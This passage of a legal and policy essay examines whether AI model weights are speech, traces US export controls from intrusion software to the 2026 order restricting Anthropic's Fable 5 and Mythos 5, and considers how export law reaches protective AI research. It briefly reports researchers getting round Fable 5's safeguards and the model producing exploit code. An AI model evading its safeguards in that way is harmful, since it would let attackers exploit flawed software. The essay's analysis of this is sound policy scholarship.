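Like Snuffle, much of the code in AI research is written in a language that other programmers can read, and researchers publish it so that others can check their results. Under *Junger* and the reasoning in *Corley*, the First Amendment would protect a program for examining a model's inner workings.

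The outcome is harder to predict for a tool that finds software flaws. Its source code is expression because it explains a method to other defenders, but running it may also produce a working route into a hospital's computers. A court that followed the Sixth Circuit would give that capability heavy weight, and the government could probably point to a more concrete danger than it ever did with Snuffle, which could only hide messages.

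A rule could still fail because of how officials administer it. If the Commerce Department required a licence to publish such code, set itself no deadline and allowed no appeal to a judge, the rule would have the faults that Patel and Fletcher identified. The government could avoid these faults by adopting the *Freedman* safeguards. It has rarely wanted to, because explaining in court why code is dangerous may require revealing secrets.

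### Are model weights speech?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a large model has many billions of them. Anyone who has the weights and knows the model's architecture can run the model on suitable hardware. Some companies publish their models' weights, and others keep them on their own servers.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in *Lawfare* in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. The encryption cases protected source code because people write it and read it. No person writes a model's weights, and nobody can learn much by reading them. A programmer can find the line of code that blocks questions about nerve gas and disagree with it, but in a trained model the same behaviour comes from a great many numbers acting together, none of which means anything on its own. On this view,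 weights are closer to the object code that Fletcher left undecided, or to a machine part.

There are at least three replies to this.

One argument for treating weights as speech is that people learn from them. Interpretability researchers study weights and need the actual numbers to check one another's findings. This is a good argument for protecting researchers who share weights as evidence. As a general argument it is too broad, because geologists also learn a great deal from rocks, and shipping a rock isn't speech.

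Another compares weights to a digital recording. Nobody can read a music file either, but the law protects it because a player turns it back into the song. A developer also makes many deliberate choices about how a model should answer, particularly in safety training. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that a company can express itself by choosing which posts to show its users. But a recording contains a performance somebody has already given, while a model produces its answers later, in response to questions its developer never saw. That makes it harder to say whose speech the answers are.

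The third treats a model as a tool people need in order to speak. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used, although ink is not itself speech. EFF, which backed Bernstein's lawsuit in the 1990s, made this kind of argument in 2026 against the export controls on two Anthropic models. It wrote that "freedom of expression requires access to these tools" and that limits on AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the old limits on encryption.

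No court in the encryption cases accepted a claim this broad. Patel protected Bernstein's code as his own writing and declined to say whether people had a right to use encryption. The ink cases also involved a burden specific to the press. The government could answer that it restricted the Anthropic models because they might help users exploit flaws in software, and that people could still write whatever they liked with another model.

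Rozenshtein seems to have the stronger argument about weights in general. The encryption rulings all depended on one person explaining something to another in code, and most people who download weights only want to run the model. Nelson made roughly the same point about encryption, and it is more persuasive for weights because even experts can't read the file. The strongest exceptions would be weights published with a paper so that others can test its findings, and a rule that targeted a model because officials disliked the views in its output.

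A misuse filter has a particularly weak claim to protection as speech. Its weights produce little more than a decision to block or allow a message, so they are hardly comparable to a recording. A court might therefore protect the filter less than the chatbot it guards, although a paper explaining how the filter works would be as protected as any other.

### Standards and deadlines for AI controls

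EFF argues more convincingly that officials imposed the controls unilaterally, "without clear and fair standards", while asking other developers only to submit comparable models for voluntary testing. Patel had the same worry, that an official could have enough discretion to punish a speaker while claiming to protect the country. EFF accepts that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may eventually justify limited rules.

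Rozenshtein could agree with much of this, since denying a general right to distribute weights doesn't mean accepting arbitrary controls. The *Freedman* safeguards, however, apply only to schemes closely connected to expression. If running a model is more like operating a machine, its developer has to rely on ordinary administrative law, but the Commerce Department's export decisions are largely exempt from the usual court review.

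The type of restriction also matters. A ban on posting weights online resembles the rule Bernstein fought, but barring foreigners from using a model that stays on the company's servers restricts something less like publishing, because the company never intended to release the weights.

No appeals court appears to have decided whether weights are speech. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered a lawsuit by the mother of a teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Conway said she wasn't prepared to hold, at that early stage, that they were speech. Her decision doesn't bind other judges, and it concerned a model's output rather than its weights, but it shows that a judge may not accept the comparison with a recording.

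In 2026, Anthropic won a preliminary injunction against a separate government decision to label it a "supply chain risk". According to EFF, which supported the company in court, the government was punishing Anthropic for publicly refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and for spying on Americans. A company can win that argument without showing that its models are speech, because the speech at issue is its public refusal.

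## Export controls on security software and AI models, 2013 to 2026

By 2003, when a judge rejected Daniel Bernstein's last claim, an American who wanted to publish encryption source code had to do little more than email the government. In 2013, export officials turned to another kind of security software, tools for breaking into computers, which defenders need as much as attackers do.

### Intrusion software

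The United States and dozens of other countries coordinate their export rules through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement that covers arms and goods with both civil and military uses. The members agree on lists of items to control, and each country writes them into its own law. In December 2013, the members added items connected with "intrusion software". Companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents, and the members wanted some say over who could buy it.

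Under the definition, intrusion software had to be designed to avoid detection by a computer's monitoring tools or to defeat its defences. It also had to extract or alter data, or change the path a program normally follows so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The members controlled the products that create, deliver and operate such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

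The 2013 text's controls on technology caused much of the trouble. Suppose a researcher in Texas discovers a flaw in a German company's software. To convince the company, she explains how an intruder could get past its defences and sends a working demonstration. A criminal would need much the same information to write an attack, so on a plain reading of the text, the researcher would need a licence to export controlled technology. The requirement wouldn't stop criminals who found the same flaw, because they wouldn't apply for a licence.

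Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, served on the American expert group that spent years renegotiating the 2013 text. In her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she recalls that the wording inadvertently covered reporting flaws, responding to break-ins and coordinating defence, and that it threatened "catastrophic delays" for defenders. Those delays did not occur in the United States, where the Commerce Department proposed rules based on the text in May 2015 but dropped them after companies and researchers objected. The warning was still credible, because people responding to a break-in may need to send samples of the attack to colleagues abroad within hours.

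In December 2017, the Wassenaar members exempted technology that people exchange to report a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. The Commerce Department adopted the controls in 2021, with those exemptions and a licence exception for many other exports of security tools.

The exemptions depend on why someone shares the information, whereas the munitions list covered ciphers mainly based on what they could do. A test based on purpose suits defenders much better, but it requires officials to judge motives, and the members took four years to agree on it.

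### From satellite images to model weights

An early American control on AI software was far narrower. In January 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the EAR, began requiring a licence to export certain satellite-image analysis software to any country except Canada. The rule covered software specially designed to train a neural network to identify objects such as vehicles or houses, and only if it had four listed features, including a graphical interface for marking examples. It did not cover ordinary image-recognition programs. BIS put the software in a temporary category, where a control lapses after a year unless the bureau renews it or moves the item to a permanent entry. BIS renewed this control in 2021 and 2022.

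BIS attempted a much broader control, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes it as part of an effort to close off China's access to advanced computing. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the Commerce list to cover model weights, since anyone who copies a model's weights can use the trained model without paying to train it.

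The entry covered only models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips running continuously would need just under four months. Few companies could afford this. BIS also excluded openly published weights, much as it already excluded published encryption code. Closed models less powerful than the best open ones were excluded too, so the control would loosen automatically as open models improved, whereas the old 40-bit limit on keys had no mechanism for adjusting itself.

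According to National Law Review, the rule required a licence to export covered weights to any country, and officials would presume against granting one outside a short list of allied countries. The rule also applied to weights trained abroad in data centres that used American-designed AI chips.

Counting training operations is attractive for the same reason as counting the bits in a key. A company knows the number, and an official can check it without understanding the product. But the link between computing and ability is less fixed than the one between key length and security, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing. A fixed threshold would gradually have missed models as capable as the ones it was meant to catch.

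Nobody learned how well the rule would work. Companies were due to start complying with most of it on 15 May 2025, according to JD Supra. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

The announcement didn't change the regulations, and 4E091 stayed in them for another eighteen months. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, concluded that the promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. In July, National Law Review pointed out that officials could revive the control on weights without notice. They lost that option when a new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new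 rule removed 4E091 and the provision on weights trained abroad.

In June 2026, the department still had a dormant control on model weights. That control could not stop a company from letting foreigners query a model whose weights stayed in the country, so officials used a private letter instead.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. At 5:21 pm on Friday, the company received a letter from the government restricting both, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

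It was an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for specified exports. These letters are fairly common in the chip industry. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce has regularly used them to require licences for sales to particular customers in China, often as a first step towards a public rule. In April 2025, an is-informed letter barred Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, and the company took a $5.5 billion charge as a result. The only public record of the letter was Nvidia's filing for investors.

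In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The term "foreign person" covers foreign companies and people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in California. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply.

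Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on the spot, so that evening it switched off both models for everyone, including American security teams. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, lost access while testing the models.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter:

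- Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence for a specific export when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

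### What officials feared

Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. He gave no evidence of this in the letter and didn't explain what those users would do with the models.

The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The administration told reporters that Amazon had raised the matter and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. Both accounts could be true, since Amazon's report came after that approval. A single source also claimed that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic says officials never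 raised this, according to Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026).

Anthropic privately gave Moussouris the Amazon report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. By her account, the disputed behaviour was the models' repair of faulty code, and after several manual steps the researchers had tests to check that the fixes worked. She thought code repair was the most valuable thing an AI model can do for a defender, and that nobody could remove the disputed behaviour without making the model worse at repairs. She remembered the shirts that activists had printed with cipher code in the 1990s and felt like making a new one that read "this shirt is a munition".

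Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is a little less reassuring. It reports that in one case the model produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. That doesn't really contradict Moussouris, because one way to test a repair is to try the attack it should stop. But it does explain how an official and a security engineer could look at the same output and disagree about what it was.

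More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes them as arguing that models of this class were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Other products, including the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, could reproduce what was in the reports, and the order did not restrict OpenAI's comparable tool. Anthropic later said that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models.

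These witnesses weren't neutral. Anthropic wanted its product back, and Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had signed without having read the Amazon report. But anyone with the report could check their main factual claim by running the same tests on another model, and the government published nothing to rebut it.

The claim proves less than the signatories suggested. If a weaker model can do everything in the report, the report is poor evidence that Fable 5 had become dangerous, but that doesn't show the underlying model was ordinary. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards, and researchers got round them within days. An official who saw that might reasonably have wondered what a foreign intelligence service could do in a month.

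Hoefer describes two ways of deciding when to control a model. Officials can judge how much the model adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere, or only whether it has a sensitive ability. The argument for the second is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. The June order fits neither very well. Officials never showed publicly what Fable 5 added, and if the ability to find flaws was enough, they should have sent the same letter to other developers.

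That gap raised suspicions about motive. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks limits on exporting advanced models may sometimes be justified, pointed to the administration's open hostility to Anthropic and asked whether "something else" was driving the decision. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what the factual basis was for the military-intelligence risk, whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and whether it had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily.

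### How the order ended

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. He left Fable 5 under full control and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. Anthropic knew who was using it, and the approved organisations operated and defended critical infrastructure. With Fable 5, officials had to rely on the safeguards, which they had come to doubt.

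On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. He announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and that neither model needed a licence any longer, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) also says that the department removed the restrictions on both. In July, National Law Review described Mythos 5 as still limited to approved American institutions, but no part of the order remained in force.

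Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 stayed restricted because Anthropic had never offered it to the public. Although the licence requirement had ended, officials still had a say in practice, because the company was coordinating with the government on extending Mythos 5 to other Glasswing partners at home and abroad.

According to Frenkel and Swanson's report on the letter in *The New York Times*, officials also got Anthropic to agree to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reconsider if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. He had more leverage than officials in the 1970s, who had to rely on persuasion and vague warnings to get researchers to cooperate, because he had just taken Anthropic's best products off the market.

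As part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new misuse filter for Fable 5, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and the service sends those to Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms, but at first ordinary programmers had a somewhat worse tool for repairing software, as Moussouris had predicted.

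Other developers and foreign governments noticed the order. OpenAI reportedly accepted government approval of certain customers, and it complained that official reviews of its own model were unsustainable. At a lunch with the heads of both companies during the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that American AI companies would suffer if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* lists encryption among several technologies for which strict American controls encouraged buyers to buy from other countries. On 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which overtook Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard. The order is very unlikely to have caused this, since Moonshot must have begun the work well before June, but it gave foreign customers a reason to consider Kimi K3.

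### Is using a hosted model an export?

Suppose a lawyer in Toronto sends a question to an AI model in a Virginia data centre and receives a text answer. The model's weights never leave Virginia. If the Commerce Department was within its powers in June, that exchange was still an export of the model. If the lawyer were instead a Canadian visiting Chicago, it would be a deemed export, which is a release to a foreigner inside the United States that the law treats as a shipment to her home country.

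The EAR apply to goods, software and technology, so a court would want to know which of these the model is before asking whether Anthropic exported it. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick never identified that item, and that this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

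Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the next step, whether access counts as a "release." A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, and BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal something. Briefly seeing an item is not necessarily enough, and neither is a theoretical chance to obtain the technology. A Fable user sees an answer but not the weights, architecture or source code.

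The treatment of object code, the ready-to-run form of a program, also weakens the government's position. The regulations exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. A company can therefore give a foreign visitor in Chicago a complete working program without making a deemed export. It would be strange if letting her send questions to a program on someone else's computer counted as more of a release.

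BIS had also advised, in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that the EAR didn't cover cloud computing services. It reasoned that a company renting out computing power over the internet was providing a service and wasn't sending the customer any goods, software or technology. The industry relied on this advice for years, and the opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

| What a foreign person gets | Treatment under the Commerce rules before June 2026 |
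|---|---|
| Controlled source code, inside the United States | Deemed export |
| Object code, inside the United States | Not a deemed export |
| A model's weights, inside the United States | Probably a release of technology |
| Rented computing power | A service outside the rules |
| Answers from a hosted model | No specific rule; closest to rented computing |

The June order had its strongest legal basis in the case in the third row. Anthropic's foreign engineers work directly with the weights, and giving them access is probably a release. But they were among the first people Lutnick exempted.

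The government's best reply is based on distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train a second model, which picks up many of the first one's abilities. If an adversary can rebuild the technology from the answers, then providing the answers does, in a sense, release it. Anthropic is badly placed to deny the danger, since it has often complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have distilled its models.

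Distillation is a persuasive reason for some kind of control, but it is harder to read into the existing rules, because BIS left out object code even though people can reverse-engineer that too. Distillation also requires a huge number of questions. That could justify a limit on bulk use, or a licence for customers who look like rival laboratories, but it is a poor reason to treat three paragraphs sent to one lawyer in Toronto as an export of the whole model.

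Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who doubts that model weights are generally speech, was more sympathetic to the government. His *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) called the legal authority "plausible" and the facts "murky". He has raised the possibility that a model's individual answers are the controlled technology. If a model gives a foreign engineer information needed to build a controlled item, the company has clearly released that information, just as if it had emailed it to him. On that theory, it doesn't matter what the answer reveals about the model. But Lutnick restricted every answer to every foreigner, including recipes and tax advice. He would have needed to show which controlled items the answers helped people develop, and BIS has said that the mere possibility of access to technology isn't a release.

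Both of Lutnick's legal grounds were also narrower than his order. Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users in listed countries. He could argue that a ban on those countries alone would fail because such users would open accounts through a front company in a friendly country. Mayer Brown agrees that the models' reported abilities give the risk some basis in the public record, but calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person in the world on these grounds.

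The House members pointed to a section of the 2018 Act that calls for interagency work and public notice before the department identifies a technology as emerging. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026). His position is easier to defend for section 744.22, which exists for quick warnings to a single company, than for the emerging-technology power, which Congress tied to a public process.

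The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but a Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on whether the Treasury is a better source of authority. The emergency-powers statute behind those sanctions forbids the president to restrict "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers arguably qualify. The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the EAR's exclusion for published software. That argument seems weak, because the company had opened access to the model but kept the model itself private.

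BIS had apparently once shared the doubts about its power over remote access. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it regulate remote use of controlled technology, but Congress hadn't passed it. BIS's support for the bill doesn't prove that it lacked this power, because an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has. But that support makes the confident tone of the June letter harder to understand.

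By November, the bureau had acted without waiting for Congress. The rule that removed 4E091 also requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows the centre will rent more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide to companies based in China or certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a significant exception to the old cloud advice and raises doubts about whether the statute supports the whole requirement.

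The November rule is still easier to justify than the June letter. Most of its requirements apply to chips, which are physical goods shipped across borders, and it applies to customers tied to particular countries. It doesn't treat a computer's output as an export. An official who wanted to stop foreigners from using a hosted model would still have to make the argument that Lutnick left unexplained.

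### Legion LegalTech v. United States

A lawsuit briefly gave the federal court in Washington a chance to answer the question. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and builds it on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The company sued on 23 June, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

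Legion argued that the department had exceeded its statutory powers and, separately, that the models and their answers were informational materials. It asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction in the meantime. Anthropic, which was negotiating with Lutnick at the time, stayed out of the case and said it was grateful for the administration's partnership.

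Legion was a good plaintiff. Some of its developers had lost a tool they relied on, so it could point to a present injury, which Bernstein could not do in his final round. It also had no obvious connection with foreign military intelligence, so government lawyers would have found the breadth of the order hard to defend.

Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion filed suit, and the company then voluntarily dropped its claims, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. No judge ruled on the dispute. The encryption cases had also ended with the government relaxing its rules, though that took several years, not two weeks. The negotiations with Anthropic are enough to explain the timing, and there is no sign that officials withdrew the order because of the lawsuit. But the department never had to defend its claim that answering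 a foreigner's question is an export, and the next company to receive such a letter will have no ruling to rely on.

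## Which protective AI research could be controlled in the same way

The June 2026 order showed that officials could cut off foreigners' access to a hosted model with one letter, whether or not the law allowed it. Most protective research takes other forms, such as published papers, posted code, trained filters and methods explained to colleagues, and export law treats each of these differently.

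Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), an item needs a licence only if it is subject to the regulations and a rule also requires a licence for it. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* warns exporters not to confuse being subject to the EAR with needing a licence. Nearly everything in the United States is subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies. But items not described on the Commerce list fall into a residual class called EAR99, which companies can usually export without a licence. Research can therefore be subject to the EAR for years without anyone needing permission to share it, until officials add an entry that covers it or send a letter requiring a licence.

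### A published paper on safety training

Suppose a university group finds a training method that makes a model refuse dangerous requests more reliably, and posts its paper on a public website. The paper is outside the EAR because, according to eCFR's *Published*, the regulations exclude unclassified information that anyone can obtain and pass on, whether from a library, an open conference or the internet.

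The protection begins before publication. Researchers can send a draft to foreign co-authors, editors, reviewers and conference organisers, as long as they intend to make it public if it is accepted. They can also teach the method to foreign students in a course listed in a university's catalogue. In 1980, by contrast, cryptographers needed approval to describe their results to foreigners in a talk.

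Government funding is the most likely way to bring such work back under control. According to BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, research results normally stay outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. If the researchers accept government funding with "specific national security controls", their results qualify for this exclusion only once they have satisfied those controls. Examples include a government right to refuse permission to publish and a ban on foreign participants, but not a general reminder that the government may classify the results.

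The National Science Foundation put a clause in Leonard Adleman's 1980 grant that made him hold back sensitive results for up to sixty days. The clause looks much more like a specific control than a general reminder. An agency that funds AI safety research could add a similar one today without asking Congress for new powers. It would bind only the researchers who took the money, and officials would need another rule to make anyone apply for an export licence.

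A researcher without such funding has about the strongest free-speech claim possible, because a licence requirement would stop them from explaining an idea in words.

### Open-source interpretability code

A program that shows which parts of a model are active when it answers a question is also outside the EAR once its author posts it publicly, as long as readers are free to pass it on. A laboratory that gives its code only to people who promise not to share it hasn't published it.

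Unlike interpretability code, encryption source code has its own note in the EAR. Under that note, encryption source code in a printed book isn't subject to the regulations, but the same code in electronic form is. Philip Karn attacked this distinction in the 1990s. The note remains, but other provisions now free most published encryption code from the regulations.

However, BIS wrote the exclusion and can write exceptions to it. The current text has one for guns. A file that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm frame stays controlled even after somebody posts it online. BIS could add a similar exception for some kinds of AI software.

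The gun file is a poor analogy for interpretability code. A machine uses the file to make part of a weapon, while an interpretability program describes what happens inside an AI model. The analogy works better for a program that turns a software flaw into a working attack. Programmers who publish interpretability code could also rely on *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit's ruling on encryption code, to argue that the new exception restricted how they explain their work to each other.

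### The unpublished weights of a misuse filter

A company that keeps its filter's weights secret can't use the exclusion for published information. However, the November rule removed the Commerce list's entry for model weights, 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That entry probably wouldn't have covered a filter anyway, because its threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, far more than a program that allows or blocks messages would likely need.

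Officials who wanted to control a filter would therefore have to create a new restriction. They could put the filter in the temporary category that BIS used for satellite-image software in 2020, which lets the bureau control an item while deciding where it belongs. They could also send the developer an is-informed letter, which is quicker and applies only to that company.

The rules are harder to apply to foreign employees. According to the Harvard Law Review essay on the June order, access to weights is probably a release of technology. A company could reply that weights are more like object code, because computers run them and people can't read them, and BIS's *Export* excludes object code from the deemed-export rule. If a court agreed, the company could give the file to a Canadian engineer visiting Chicago without making a deemed export, though emailing it to her in Toronto would still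 be an export. BIS would probably reject this argument, because it placed its old weights entry among the list's technology entries.

The company could exempt the filter's weights from control by publishing them. But attackers could then test attacks on a private copy until one worked, so the exclusion for published material is almost useless for a filter. The free-speech argument against control is also weak, because a filter expresses so little.

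It isn't obvious why officials would want to restrict the export of a filter. *Locked Down*, Leicht's essay on government control of AI, describes long negotiations in which Anthropic had to demonstrate what its filters could and couldn't do before the administration accepted the release of Fable 5. Those filters also check foreign customers' messages, so an order that barred their use on foreign traffic would remove the safeguard that satisfied the government. A ban on sending copies of the weights abroad makes more sense, but the company already has its own reasons to keep those secret.

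### A hosted model that finds and repairs flaws

The June letter is the obvious precedent for controlling a hosted repair tool. The developer would rely on BIS's old advice on cloud computing. The November rule departs from that advice only for access to advanced chips, so it doesn't settle what happens when a foreigner merely asks a model to check code.

Officials might do better to focus on a model's answers than on the model itself. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the law already covers these answers, because it defines controlled information by what the information is for, regardless of whether a person wrote it. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several kinds of military equipment. Working with an expert on arms-export rules, it judged that every model produced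 information in at least one category that would probably count as controlled technical data. The testers didn't try to bypass the models' safeguards. They also didn't build anything from the answers, so some of the information may have been wrong.

On this theory, the developer is probably the exporter, since it decides who gets access. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the developer could be responsible even if a user tricked the model. The exclusion for published information often wouldn't apply, because a reply to one customer isn't a publication, even if anyone can open an account.

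How much these controls would affect a repair tool depends on what it sends back. If a hospital in Montreal asks it to check a scheduling program and receives only a corrected version, that probably doesn't help anyone make a controlled item. If the tool also returns a working attack to prove the flaw was real, the controls on intrusion software become relevant. Their exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to break-ins would protect many such exchanges, but officials wrote those exemptions for people who know whom they are writing to.

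A model usually can't determine whether a piece of information is controlled. An expert can take hours to decide, and the answer may depend on the recipient's nationality, which a user can lie about. Developers could make the model refuse every doubtful request, but a repair tool that won't discuss how attacks work would be much less useful to a defender.

The speech claim is uncertain and probably weak, since it would rest on EFF's untested argument about access to AI tools. A developer might have a better case against a rule that banned particular answers because of their content.

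### A laboratory method explained to a foreign colleague

Suppose an engineer at an AI company in San Francisco explains an unpublished safety-training method to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa. Under BIS's *Release*, speaking to a foreign person can release technology, just as handing over a document can. If the method is subject to the EAR, the conversation is a deemed export to India. If the colleague were a permanent resident of the United States, he wouldn't count as a foreign person, and the same explanation would need no licence.

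Whether the method is subject to the EAR depends largely on the company's plans, even though the engineer could describe it in exactly the same words in either case. The fundamental-research exclusion applies if scientists ordinarily publish this kind of research and the team intends to publish it and is free to do so. Once the company decides to keep the method as a trade secret, BIS treats it as subject to the EAR.

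A company that hides a safety method from its competitors also makes the method easier for the government to control. This effect is unintended, but it is useful for safety because it gives companies another reason to publish.

The engineer probably wouldn't need a licence today unless an existing entry covered the method. A new entry or a letter could quickly change that. The June letter covered Anthropic's foreign staff, and its withdrawal on 30 June expressly lifted the requirement for deemed exports too, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

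Companies in other industries handle the problem with a technology control plan, which sets out who may see controlled information and how the company checks. Just Security recommends such plans for AI laboratories, with staff screening, physical security and logs of how employees use internal models. A plan can work for a few sensitive projects, but covering safety research in general would be a serious burden because foreign nationals are a substantial part of the American AI workforce in important technical fields.

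The free speech claim is stronger here than for model weights, because one person is explaining an idea to another. It is weaker than an author's claim, because the employer has already forbidden both people to repeat the idea outside the company. In practice, the employer would also have to decide whether to sue, and Anthropic chose to negotiate in June.

| Item | What could reach it | What would free it | Speech claim |
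|---|---|---|---|
| Published paper on safety training | Conditions on a government grant, before publication | Exclusion for published information | Very strong |
| Open-source interpretability code | A new exception to that exclusion, like the one for gun files | Exclusion for published information | Strong |
| Unpublished weights of a misuse filter | A new list entry or an is-informed letter | Publishing the weights, which would help attackers | Weak |
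| Hosted model that repairs flaws | An is-informed letter, or controls on particular answers | Advice that cloud computing is a service, and exemptions for reporting flaws | Uncertain, probably weak |
| Unpublished method explained to a foreign colleague | The deemed-export rule, once officials list the method or send a letter | Exclusion for fundamental research, if the team intends to publish | Fairly strong |

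The government could also put some of this work under a secrecy order or classify it. It could issue a secrecy order only if somebody applied for a patent, and it could classify the research only if it had paid for it or otherwise controlled it. A patent application under a secrecy order also loses the EAR's exclusion for published patents.

### Could officials screen AI safety papers?

A voluntary scheme like the one the NSA ran in the 1980s would be legally easier now. If researchers choose to show a paper to the government before publication and release it in line with the review, BIS still regards the work as intended for publication, so they keep the exclusion.

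The practical obstacles are much greater. Wallerstein warned in 1982 that anyone copying the scheme would need to account for cryptography's unusual features. The field had only a few dozen researchers, most of them working colleagues, who published fewer than a hundred papers a year. The NSA understood the subject because it used ciphers every day, and few papers caused it any trouble. He thought other fields of science lacked these features, which made it far harder for the government to judge how a single paper would affect national security.

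AI safety is clearly too large a field to meet the first of these conditions. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) alone has 22 authors, who work at universities and research groups in the United States, Britain, Canada and France. An exact count of the field would depend on whether it includes, say, an engineer who spends half her time on filters, but any reasonable definition would include more than a few dozen people.

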